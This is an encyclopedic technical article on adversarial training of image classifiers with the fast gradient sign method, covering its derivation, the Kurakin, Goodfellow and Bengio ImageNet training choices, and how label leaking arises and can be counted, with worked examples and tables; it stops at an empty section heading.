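# Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method: label leaking and the variants of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio

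## What fast gradient sign training is and where it came from

Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method is a way to make image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In adversarial training, the developer generates such pictures to fool the network during training and teaches it to label them correctly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the least computation of the common ways to generate them, because it needs only one extra gradient computation per picture. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same network in 1,996 seconds with FGSM and in 6,954 seconds with the multi-step attack that has since become standard.

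### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimisation routine called L-BFGS to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network put it in a wrong class of their choosing. They found such a change for every picture, on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Many of the examples also transferred to other networks, including those with a different design or trained on a separate set of pictures.

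The perturbation budget, written epsilon or ε, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Digital images usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the budget is given in levels out of 255. A colour pixel has three such numbers, and the limit applies to each. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the original argument for this kind of limit in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*: a classifier should not react to a change smaller than one level, because the change disappears when a camera or a file format rounds the value. In practice researchers use larger budgets, commonly 8 levels on small photographs, on the looser ground that people barely notice the difference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, stopped at 16 levels in most of their experiments because changes up to that size look like faint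 noise, if they are visible at all.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a named attack with a named budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8 levels. Ideally, robust accuracy would count the images for which no allowed change causes a mistake. Researchers can't try every change, so they count the images that the classifier still labels correctly under the attacks they have. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this makes any measured robust accuracy an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

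### Deriving the method

A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, meaning how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights downhill. An attacker can run the same computation with the weights held fixed and ask how fast the loss changes as each *pixel* changes. Write g₁, g₂, …, gₙ for those rates and δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ for the changes to the n pixel values. For small changes the loss is roughly linear:

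L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the right-hand side as large as possible while every δ stays between −ε and +ε. Each pixel appears in its own term, so each can be settled separately: move it up by the full ε if its gradient is positive and down by the full ε if it is negative. That is the whole method, and in one line it reads

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and ∇ₓL for the list of gradients g. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), derives the same result for other ways of limiting the change; each limit brings its own way of adding up the gradients, and the sign rule belongs to the per-pixel limit.

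Three pixels are enough to see it work. Suppose a classifier tells handwritten 3s from 7s with the score

0.5 × (pixel 1) − 0.3 × (pixel 2) + 0.2 × (pixel 3) − 40

and answers "3" when the score is positive. A picture of a 3 has pixel values 120, 90 and 60, which gives a score of 5. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), the loss is 0.007. The gradients are about −0.0033, +0.0020 and −0.0013. FGSM throws away their sizes and keeps their signs, so with a budget of 8 the pixels become 112, 98 and 52. The score is now −3, the classifier answers "7", and the loss has jumped to 3.05.

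The linear approximation gives a loss of only 0.06 here, which is much too low. Its direction is still exactly right, because this loss rises whenever the score falls, and the score is linear. For the same reason, FGSM finds the exact worst change within the budget for logistic regression. Of the eight ways to move each of the three pixels up or down by 8 levels, only this one flips the answer.

The score fell by 8 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 8. For any linear score, the change is ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the pixel weights, or εmn for n pixels with an average absolute weight of m. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel moves by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues centred their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect, whereas a common suspicion at the time was that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was responsible.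 Their 3-versus-7 classifier, a logistic regression, had an error rate of 1.6% on normal digits and 99% after FGSM with a budget of about 64 levels.

The growth is slower than εmn suggests, though. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) noted that typical weights shrink as the number of inputs grows, because designers initialise networks to keep signals about the same size from layer to layer. Since m falls in proportion to 1/√n, the total grows only in proportion to √n. They proved this for most standard architectures before training and found the same dependence on image size in trained networks. FGSM keeps its advantage over random noise even with these smaller weights. If all the weights have the same magnitude, random changes of +ε or −ε mostly cancel and typically move the score by εm√n, so FGSM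 moves it √n times as far. That factor is about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and about 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to have adversarial examples, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. Whether this is the main cause of adversarial examples remains open. Salvatore and colleagues list several rival explanations, including that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes can erase. They add their own explanation, based on the geometry of the regions that a network assigns to each class. Whichever explanation is right, FGSM requires only that the gradient at the original picture remain a fair guide to the loss over a distance of ε. Much of the later trouble with FGSM training comes from networks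 for which this stops being true.

### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the goal of adversarial training in the form that the field now uses:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. The idea goes back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s, and two groups applied versions of it to neural networks in 2015.

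For each batch of images, the developer uses an attack to approximately solve the inner problem, then updates the weights, treating the altered images as ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this for smooth functions because it shows that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Its assumptions don't hold here, since real networks are not smooth everywhere and the attack only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

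FGSM training approximates the inner maximum with a single step. The FGSM image is only one of the allowed images, so its loss can never exceed the true maximum and may fall well short of it. Training on FGSM images therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is low. The network may become robust to the FGSM image but stay vulnerable to other images within the budget.

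### Stronger attacks and the standard test

Iterative attacks improve on single-step attacks such as FGSM by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. The version in Kurakin and colleagues' physical-world paper changes every pixel by one level per step, then clips any pixel that is outside the budget back to the budget's limit. With a budget of 8, it takes ten steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure with a free choice of step size and, in Mądry and colleagues' version, a random starting point within the budget. The number in a name like PGD-10 is the number of steps.

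A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD, and its clean accuracy was 87.3%. With a budget of 8 levels, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

All of those attacks were white-box. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Someone without access to a network's gradients can still try a transfer attack, which computes the adversarial example on a different network and then uses it on the target. Mądry and colleagues' network was 64.2% accurate on PGD-7 images computed on an independently trained copy, and 50.0% accurate on images computed on the network itself. Transfer attacks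 still threaten deployed systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled commercial models that interpret images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with plain PGD computed on public models.

PGD can also make a defence look stronger than it is, for instance when its step size is wrong for the network or when the network is so confident that the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, one searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and one (Square Attack) uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce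 and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published models and nearly always got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. For 13 models it was more than ten points lower. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and it has become the usual benchmark.

### The first FGSM training experiment

In 2014, before any of this testing machinery existed, there was a hint that training on adversarial examples might improve a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Szegedy and colleagues had tried it on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, by mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. Their small network got below 1.2% test error, compared with 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. But the gain appeared only when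 they also perturbed the network's internal layers, and L-BFGS was too slow for much experimenting.

FGSM removed the cost. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted mixture of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM counterpart:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5, their initial guess, which worked well enough that they didn't try other values. The attack always uses the current weights, so the network never trains on examples made with earlier ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later showed that, when ε is small, the equal mixture amounts to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. This penalty is ε/2 times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients, and it discourages the network from being sensitive to its input.

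The budget was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 of the 256 pixel levels. That would be a very large change to a photograph, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits after a change of that size.

Adversarial training reduced the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84% for a network with 240 units per layer that already used dropout. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had 1.14% error. With adversarial training, it averaged 0.782% over five runs. They chose the length of training for these runs by the error on *adversarial* validation images. The improvements are real but small. The MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, so the first amounts to ten fewer errors, and Goodfellow and colleagues called the final figure statistically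 indistinguishable from a competing method's 0.79%.

Adversarial training had a far larger effect on adversarial digits, reducing error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect, as expected from the cancellation argument. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM digits, depending on the kind of noise. The adversarially trained network still assigned high probability to its remaining wrong answers, 81.4% on average.

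The robustness figure now looks less trustworthy than the clean one. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network with the same single-step attack they had trained it on, and Mądry and colleagues later warned that FGSM-only evaluations are not fully reliable. FGSM digits computed on the original network also caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from digits computed on the adversarially trained network itself, even though an attacker with full access ought to do at least as well as one without. The gap is small and may be chance, but a misleading gradient would produce this kind of reversal, and so would label leaking, in which the alteration itself gives away the correct label.

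Early results suggested that adversarial training made a classifier more accurate on ordinary images as well as harder to fool, which left little reason not to use it everywhere. Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step training to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and more than a million photographs. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that limits overfitting. This helps on a small dataset such as MNIST, where overfitting is the main problem. On ImageNet, even good networks struggle to fit the training images, and the constraint makes that harder.

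Later defences, which mostly train against stronger attacks, lose much more clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. All 96 had lower clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, by 7.59 points on average. The most robust model in the collection has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8 levels.

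## Setting up the training batch, the perturbation size and the model

Adversarial training on ImageNet required a much larger network than training on handwritten digits, and several new decisions about what to put in each training batch. Kurakin and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional network that Google researchers had designed for ImageNet. For most of their training, they replaced plain FGSM with a variant that takes a single step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

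### The training loop

Training starts from random weights and then repeats four operations:

1. Read a batch of m = 32 labelled photographs.
2. Make adversarial versions of the first k = 16, using the network's current weights.
3. Put these in place of their originals, alongside the 16 untouched photographs.
4. Update the weights once on the new batch.

Fifty machines did this synchronously, each with its own batch of 32 images, so every update used 1,600 images. Accuracy peaked after 130,000 to 150,000 updates, and Kurakin and colleagues stopped at about 150,000 because further training could lower accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. By then the model had trained on about 240 million images, equivalent to nearly 190 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Only half the images need the extra gradient computation, so an update takes roughly 1.5 times as much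 computation as in ordinary training.

Unlike in the 2014 experiment, an update uses either the clean image or its adversarial version, never both. The loss is a weighted average:

Loss = [ sum of L over the clean images + λ · sum of L over the adversarial images ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

The batch contains k adversarial images, and λ is the weight of each one in the loss relative to a clean image. With λ = 0.3, the 16 clean images have a total weight of 16 and the 16 adversarial images a total of 4.8. Adversarial images make up half the batch but only 23% (4.8/20.8) of the weight in the loss, compared with half in the 2014 loss.

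### Mixing clean and adversarial images

The batch matters because Inception v3 uses batch normalisation. For each feature in a layer, batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the other images in the batch therefore affect how the network processes each image. At test time an image may arrive alone, so the network instead uses running averages of these statistics from training.

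Kurakin and colleagues recommended batch normalisation for training at this scale, but found it was important for every batch to contain both clean and adversarial images. They didn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that all-clean and all-adversarial batches would have different averages, and the running averages would then fit neither kind.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio also varied the number of adversarial images per batch. The table shows their results in percent, with robust accuracy measured under the least-likely-class step. The values in the second column are based on the assumption that λ stayed at 0.3.

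| Adversarial images out of 32 | Share of loss weight | Clean accuracy | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.2 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 9 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| 16 | 23 | 77.6 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| 24 | 47 | 77.1 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| 32 | 100 | 76.3 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 75.8 |

Four adversarial images per batch were enough for most of the gain. Going from 16 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and hardly changed robust accuracy, so making half the batch adversarial looked like a sensible compromise. But the test used the same single-step attack as the training, and a stronger attack can reverse the ranking of these settings.

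Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, showed this on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-152, another large image classifier, with 30-step PGD at a budget of 16, then attacked it with up to 2,000 steps towards a randomly chosen class. The network trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images was 56.2% accurate under ten steps and 20.9% under 2,000. The network trained only on adversarial images was 52.5% accurate under ten steps and 39.2% under 2,000, so a ten-step test would have favoured the less robust network. However, training only on adversarial images reduced clean accuracy from 78.0% to 62.3%.

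Mixing reduced robustness more when the training attack was weaker. Under the 2,000-step test, mixed training scored 3.2% with ten-step training attacks and 0.0% with five-step ones, while adversarial-only training scored 36.8% and 35.9%. Xie and Yuille didn't test single-step training attacks, but the trend suggests that mixed batches would also do badly with them.

They blamed batch normalisation, arguing that clean and adversarial images follow different distributions and that one set of averages can't describe both. When they gave each kind of image its own batch-normalisation layers and shared all the other weights, accuracy under the 2,000-step attack rose to 38.3%. Group normalisation, which computes its averages within a single image, reached 39.0% under the same attack and 67.5% on clean images. They also found that ordinary mixed batches could withstand strong attacks when the perturbation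 budget was smaller, such as 8.

Five years later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, found the problem at a budget of 8 as well, on CIFAR-10. Their network, trained on mixed batches with PGD, was 49.75% accurate under PGD-10 but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. Separate batch normalisation raised the AutoAttack figure to 46.19%. To find out why, they tried separating only part of the layer. Separating only the scales and shifts gave 44.63%, and separating only the averages gave 42.96%. At a budget of 16 the difference was much larger, 23.43% against 10.64%, so the mismatch in averages can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network is learning two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, and needs some separate parameters for each.

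With separate layers for clean and adversarial images, one set has to be chosen at test time without knowing whether an incoming image is adversarial, as *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out. With the layers for clean images, Zhang and colleagues' network had 94.91% clean accuracy but 0.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. The method in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) keeps only the layers trained on adversarial images and uses them for all images.

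A developer who cares only about clean accuracy can keep the batch-normalization set for clean images instead. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* and called the method AdvProp. On four ResNets, ordinary mixing of clean and adversarial images lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. On the larger and newer EfficientNet-B7, even ordinary mixing raised accuracy, from 84.5% to 85.1%, and AdvProp reached 85.2%. Xie and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2016 result to stronger networks and a smaller perturbation budget, 4 instead of 16. Their smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, did best with a single attack step of one pixel level.

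Mixed losses are still used. The method in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) saves computation by attacking only the most influential images in each batch, and adds a weighted clean loss over the whole batch to protect clean accuracy. For single-step training aimed at robustness, an all-adversarial batch or separate normalisation is a safer starting point, with a strong iterative attack to check the result.

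### Drawing a new budget for each image

Kurakin and colleagues observed that a network trained with one fixed epsilon became robust only at that epsilon, though they gave no figures. A possible reason is that plain FGSM, as *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes, changes each pixel by the full epsilon or not at all, so the network never trains on the changes in between. It can learn to classify pictures correctly when they are perturbed by exactly 8 levels and still fail when they are perturbed by 4.

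Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, observed this failure directly. They studied CIFAR-10 networks that had suddenly lost their robustness to iterative attacks during single-step training, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. For each image, they tested 100 points along the line from the original to the single-step adversarial example. The networks classified many images correctly at both ends of the line but misclassified them along a stretch in between. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also reports that smaller steps fool a collapsed network more often than the full step. Kim and colleagues blamed the fixed size of the step, not its direction. They proposed trying several step sizes on each image and training on the example made with the smallest step that fools the network.

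The 2016 remedy was simpler: Kurakin and colleagues drew epsilon at random for every adversarial image. Their code takes a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, discards anything beyond two standard deviations, and drops the minus signs. The result lies between 0 and 16, with small values the most common. Writing φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative probability, the mean draw is

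8 × [φ(0) − φ(2)] / [Φ(2) − Φ(0)] = 8 × (0.3989 − 0.0540) / 0.4772 ≈ 5.8

and the share of draws below 4 levels, which is half a standard deviation, is

[Φ(0.5) − Φ(0)] / [Φ(2) − Φ(0)] = 0.1915 / 0.4772 ≈ 40%

Only 28% of the perturbation sizes drawn exceed 8, and 9% exceed 12. Over the run, the network trains on attacked versions of each photograph about 90 times, with perturbations of many different sizes.

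These modest draws probably help explain why the 2016 network lost so little clean accuracy. Training at a consistently large budget lowers accuracy much more. *SORA* (2026) gives CIFAR-10 results for N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds noise before the step. Clean accuracy was 87.40% with a training budget of 4, 79.05% with 8 and 61.20% with 16, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 66.44% to 48.73% and then 29.23%. MultiGrad, another single-step method in the comparison, had 36.65% robust accuracy at a budget of 12 and 0.00% at 16.

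A fixed budget is less of a problem in multi-step training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at one budget each and tested them with PGD-20 at several. At a budget of 4, the network trained at 8 was 65.71% accurate, slightly better than the 65.51% of the network trained at 4. Robustness didn't carry over from the smaller budget to the larger. At a budget of 8, the network trained at 4 was 36.57% accurate, against 43.10% for the network trained at 8. So the narrow robustness that Kurakin and colleagues saw seems to be mainly a weakness of single-step training.

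Random budgets have a drawback in multi-step training, too. When Hou and Liu drew the budget uniformly instead of fixing it at 8, clean accuracy rose from 84.07% to 87.59%, but robust accuracy at 8 fell from 43.10% to 39.21%. Their own method also trains on a range of budgets, but gives the network the current budget as an extra input. With that input always set to 8, the network beat fixed-budget training on both measures, with 87.44% clean and 45.16% robust accuracy. For FGSM, drawing the budget at random adds little computation and protects against a known failure, but if only one large budget matters, much of the training uses attacks that are too weak.

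### Regularisers, activation functions and network size

Kurakin and colleagues also tried delaying the attack, training on clean images alone for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 updates. The length of the delay changed final clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The longer delays reduced robust accuracy by up to 4 points at large perturbation sizes, while the effect of the 10,000-update delay was not statistically significant. They chose 10,000 for convenience, since many experiments could then start from the same partly trained network. Increasing the perturbation size gradually doesn't seem to help much either. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, did this over the first 10 to 20 passes through CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed within 0.4 points of the 48.51% they got without it.

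Inception v3 normally uses dropout, weight decay and label smoothing as regularisers. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. Turning off dropout, label smoothing or both lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points and raised robust accuracy under single-step attacks by 1 to 1.5 points. Pang and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction with PGD training, where moderate label smoothing raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 49.20%. Neither result is a strong reason to change the default.

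Reducing weight decay lowered both clean and robust accuracy in the 2016 experiments, and Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. They recommend 5 × 10⁻⁴ for CIFAR-10, but published methods have used values from 1 × 10⁻⁴ upwards. A 7-point difference can easily exceed the gain from a new training method, so comparisons between methods mean little unless they all use the same weight decay or it is tuned separately for each.

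A smaller decision is whether batch normalisation uses the current batch's averages or the running averages while the attack generates adversarial images. In Pang and colleagues' tests on a small ResNet, running averages raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 83.48% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Xie and Yuille used running averages for training itself during the last ten passes, which raised accuracy under their 2,000-step attack by 3.0 points without extra computation.

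Activation functions, which transform the output of each unit, gave less consistent results. Inception v3 uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Kurakin and colleagues tried functions that limit large values:

- ReLU6 stops rising at 6. Clean accuracy was 77.7%, against 77.5% for ReLU. Accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack rose from 30.2% to 39.8% at a budget of 2, but only from 3.1% to 4.1% at 8.
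- ReluDecay divides ReLU's output by 1 + β · ReLU(x)², so large inputs give small outputs. With β = 0.1, accuracy under the same attack was 47.0% at a budget of 2 and 6.5% at 8. Clean accuracy fell to 75.3%, and accuracy under the single-step attack at 8 fell from 75.5% to 67.0%.
- The tanh function flattens out in both directions. It lost 3 points of clean accuracy and did slightly worse than ReLU at a budget of 8, both under the iterative least-likely-class attack and under the basic iterative attack.

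They suggested such functions as an additional defence against iterative attacks, but the case is weak. The gains nearly disappear at a budget of 8, and ReluDecay with β = 0.1 did worse than ReLU under the basic iterative attack. A function that flattens out also shrinks the gradients an attacker relies on, so part of the gain may come from a less effective attack. Smooth functions that keep rising have since done better. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, raised PGD-10 accuracy from 53.58% to 54.30%, while tanh lowered it to 49.12%. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) adds that the benefit of smooth functions depends on the weight decay, which should not be applied to batch normalisation's scales and shifts.

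Network size had a clearer effect. Kurakin and colleagues multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Doubling the filters gives roughly four times as many weights, because each layer has twice as many inputs and outputs. Clean accuracy rose with width, so they measured robustness as adversarial accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, this ratio peaked at an intermediate width. With adversarial training, it kept rising under single-step attacks and came close to 1 at double width. It generally rose under iterative attacks too, but stayed far below 1.

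Greater depth also helps. Adding two Inception blocks reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training from 0.8 to 0.6 points. In Xie and Yuille's adversarial-only training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by 2.4 points, while the same change in ordinary training raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points. Robust accuracy rose from 42.2% at 152 layers to 46.7% at 638, and was still rising.

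## How label leaking works and how to detect it

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking when they trained Inception v3 on plain FGSM images and tested it with the same attack. The network classified the attacked photographs more accurately than the originals. When they trained and tested with the least-likely-class step, which doesn't use the true label, accuracy fell under attack as usual. The table gives both results in percent.

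| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Least-likely-class step | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

Both networks trained for 150,000 updates at the same initial learning rate. FGSM also raised top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five most probable, from 93.2% on clean images to 96.9% at a budget of 8. An attack that helps the classifier is broken, so these figures are not evidence of robustness. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that FGSM adds information about the correct label to the image and that the network had learned to use it. Other single-step attacks that use the true label had the same effect to a lesser degree.

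### Counting leaked labels

The accuracies alone give a minimum for the number of images involved. Let a be the number of images that the network gets wrong when clean and right when attacked, and b the number that it gets right when clean and wrong when attacked. All other images count the same way both times, so for the 50,000 test images at a budget of 8

a − b = 50,000 × (0.887 − 0.766) = 6,050

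Since b can't be negative, a is at least 6,050. The network misclassified 11,700 clean images, so FGSM corrected more than half of those mistakes.

The 2016 definition of a leaked label compares two attacks and leaves the clean image out. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the image altered with the true label but misclassifies the same image altered without it. That gives a simple procedure:

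1. Fix the network's weights and choose a budget.
2. Alter each test image with FGSM, using its true label, and record whether the network's answer is right.
3. Go back to the original image, alter it with a label-free attack of the same budget, and record the answer again.
4. Count the images with a right answer in step 2 and a wrong one in step 3.

Here is the count for an invented test set of 100 images:

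| Number of images | Clean | Attacked with the true label | Attacked without it | Leaked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right | right | no |
| 10 | right | right | wrong | yes |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 12 | wrong | right | wrong | yes |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |

Clean accuracy is 75%, accuracy under FGSM is 85%, and 22 labels have leaked. Ten of those belong to images that the network already classified correctly, so comparing clean and attacked answers would miss them. Accuracy under the label-free attack is 65%. The 20-point difference between the two attacks is again a lower bound on the leakage, because the two images in the fourth row partly offset the 22.

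The definition can also overcount leaks, because the label-free attack is sometimes stronger on a particular image even when no label has leaked. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues put the error of ordinarily trained networks under FGSM at roughly 63% to 69%, so their accuracy was at least 31%. Their ordinary Inception v3 was 27.2% accurate under the least-likely-class step at a budget of 8. The definition would therefore count about 1,900 of 50,000 labels as leaked from a network that had never trained on an adversarial example. It makes sense to run the same count on an ordinary network and look at the difference between the two counts.

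Kurakin and colleagues found that the MNIST classifier from the 2014 experiment leaked labels too. At worst, it did so on 79 of the 10,000 test digits, at a budget of about 77 levels. Nobody had noticed because FGSM caused far more errors than it corrected. At 64 levels the classifier made about 1,790 errors, compared with about 78 on clean digits, and error under attack exceeded clean error at all seven budgets the paper lists, from 13 to 128 levels. The symptom seen on ImageNet, higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, would also have been slight on MNIST, because correcting all 78 clean errors would have raised accuracy by only 0.78 points.

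Label leaking also can't fully explain why, in 2014, the adversarially trained network misclassified slightly more FGSM digits computed on another network than FGSM digits computed on itself. The difference was about 170 digits, but at most 79 labels leaked.

### A two-class example

The simplest case has two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and a classifier that answers with the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels. To raise the loss, FGSM must push the score down for an image of class +1 and up for an image of class −1. Writing w for the pixel weights, the attacked image is

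x′ = x − ε · y · sign(w)

For a linear model, FGSM uses the same pattern of pluses and minuses, sign(w), for every image. The label determines only whether FGSM adds or subtracts the pattern, so anyone who knows the pattern can recover the label by checking which it did. Goodfellow and colleagues had already called a linear model's response to such faint signals "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures.

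To check, multiply each pixel by its sign in the pattern and add up the results. Suppose that the image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured from each pixel's average. The pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the budget is 0.03, or about 8 levels. The pattern contributes 0.03 per pixel, always in the same direction, for a total of

0.03 × 10,000 = 300

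The picture's own contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only

0.2 × √10,000 = 20

The perturbation is 15% as large as the normal variation at any single pixel, but 15 times as large over the whole image. The general ratio is ε√n/σ, for n pixel values with standard deviation σ, so labels leak more easily in larger images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a budget of 2 levels is enough to reach the same ratio of 15. This may be why the ImageNet network gained almost ten points even at the smallest budget in the table.

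The linear classifier can't exploit any of this, because FGSM always lowers its score for the correct class, but a network that treats large sums differently from small ones can. Suppose the sum, S, averages +20 for clean images of class +1 and −20 for clean images of class −1, and that answering with the sign of S is right for 84% of clean images. FGSM at 0.03 moves the averages to −280 and +280, so the answer is almost always wrong. The network can correct this by giving the opposite answer whenever S is above 150 or below −150. Clean images almost never reach those values, so clean accuracy stays at 84%, while attacked images almost always do, so accuracy under FGSM rises to nearly 100%.

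FGSM doesn't account for the exception because it computes its gradient at the clean image, where only the ordinary rule applies. But the classifier is still easy to fool. A budget of 0.01, about 2.5 levels, moves the averages to −80 and +80, which is too little to trigger the exception, and accuracy drops to almost zero. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient at the altered image, so it reverses direction where further steps would start to help the classifier.

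Real images and networks are more complicated. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, which can make the picture's own contribution larger or smaller than 20, depending on how finely the pattern alternates. A deep network's gradient varies from picture to picture, so there is no single fixed pattern, and ImageNet has a thousand labels instead of two. The pattern also changes as the weights change during training. Ordinary training doesn't directly push the network towards producing a readable pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so the weight update can't take into account how the attack will change with the weights. The update only trains the network to give the right answer for the pattern that the current weights produced.

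### Label information in deep networks' perturbations

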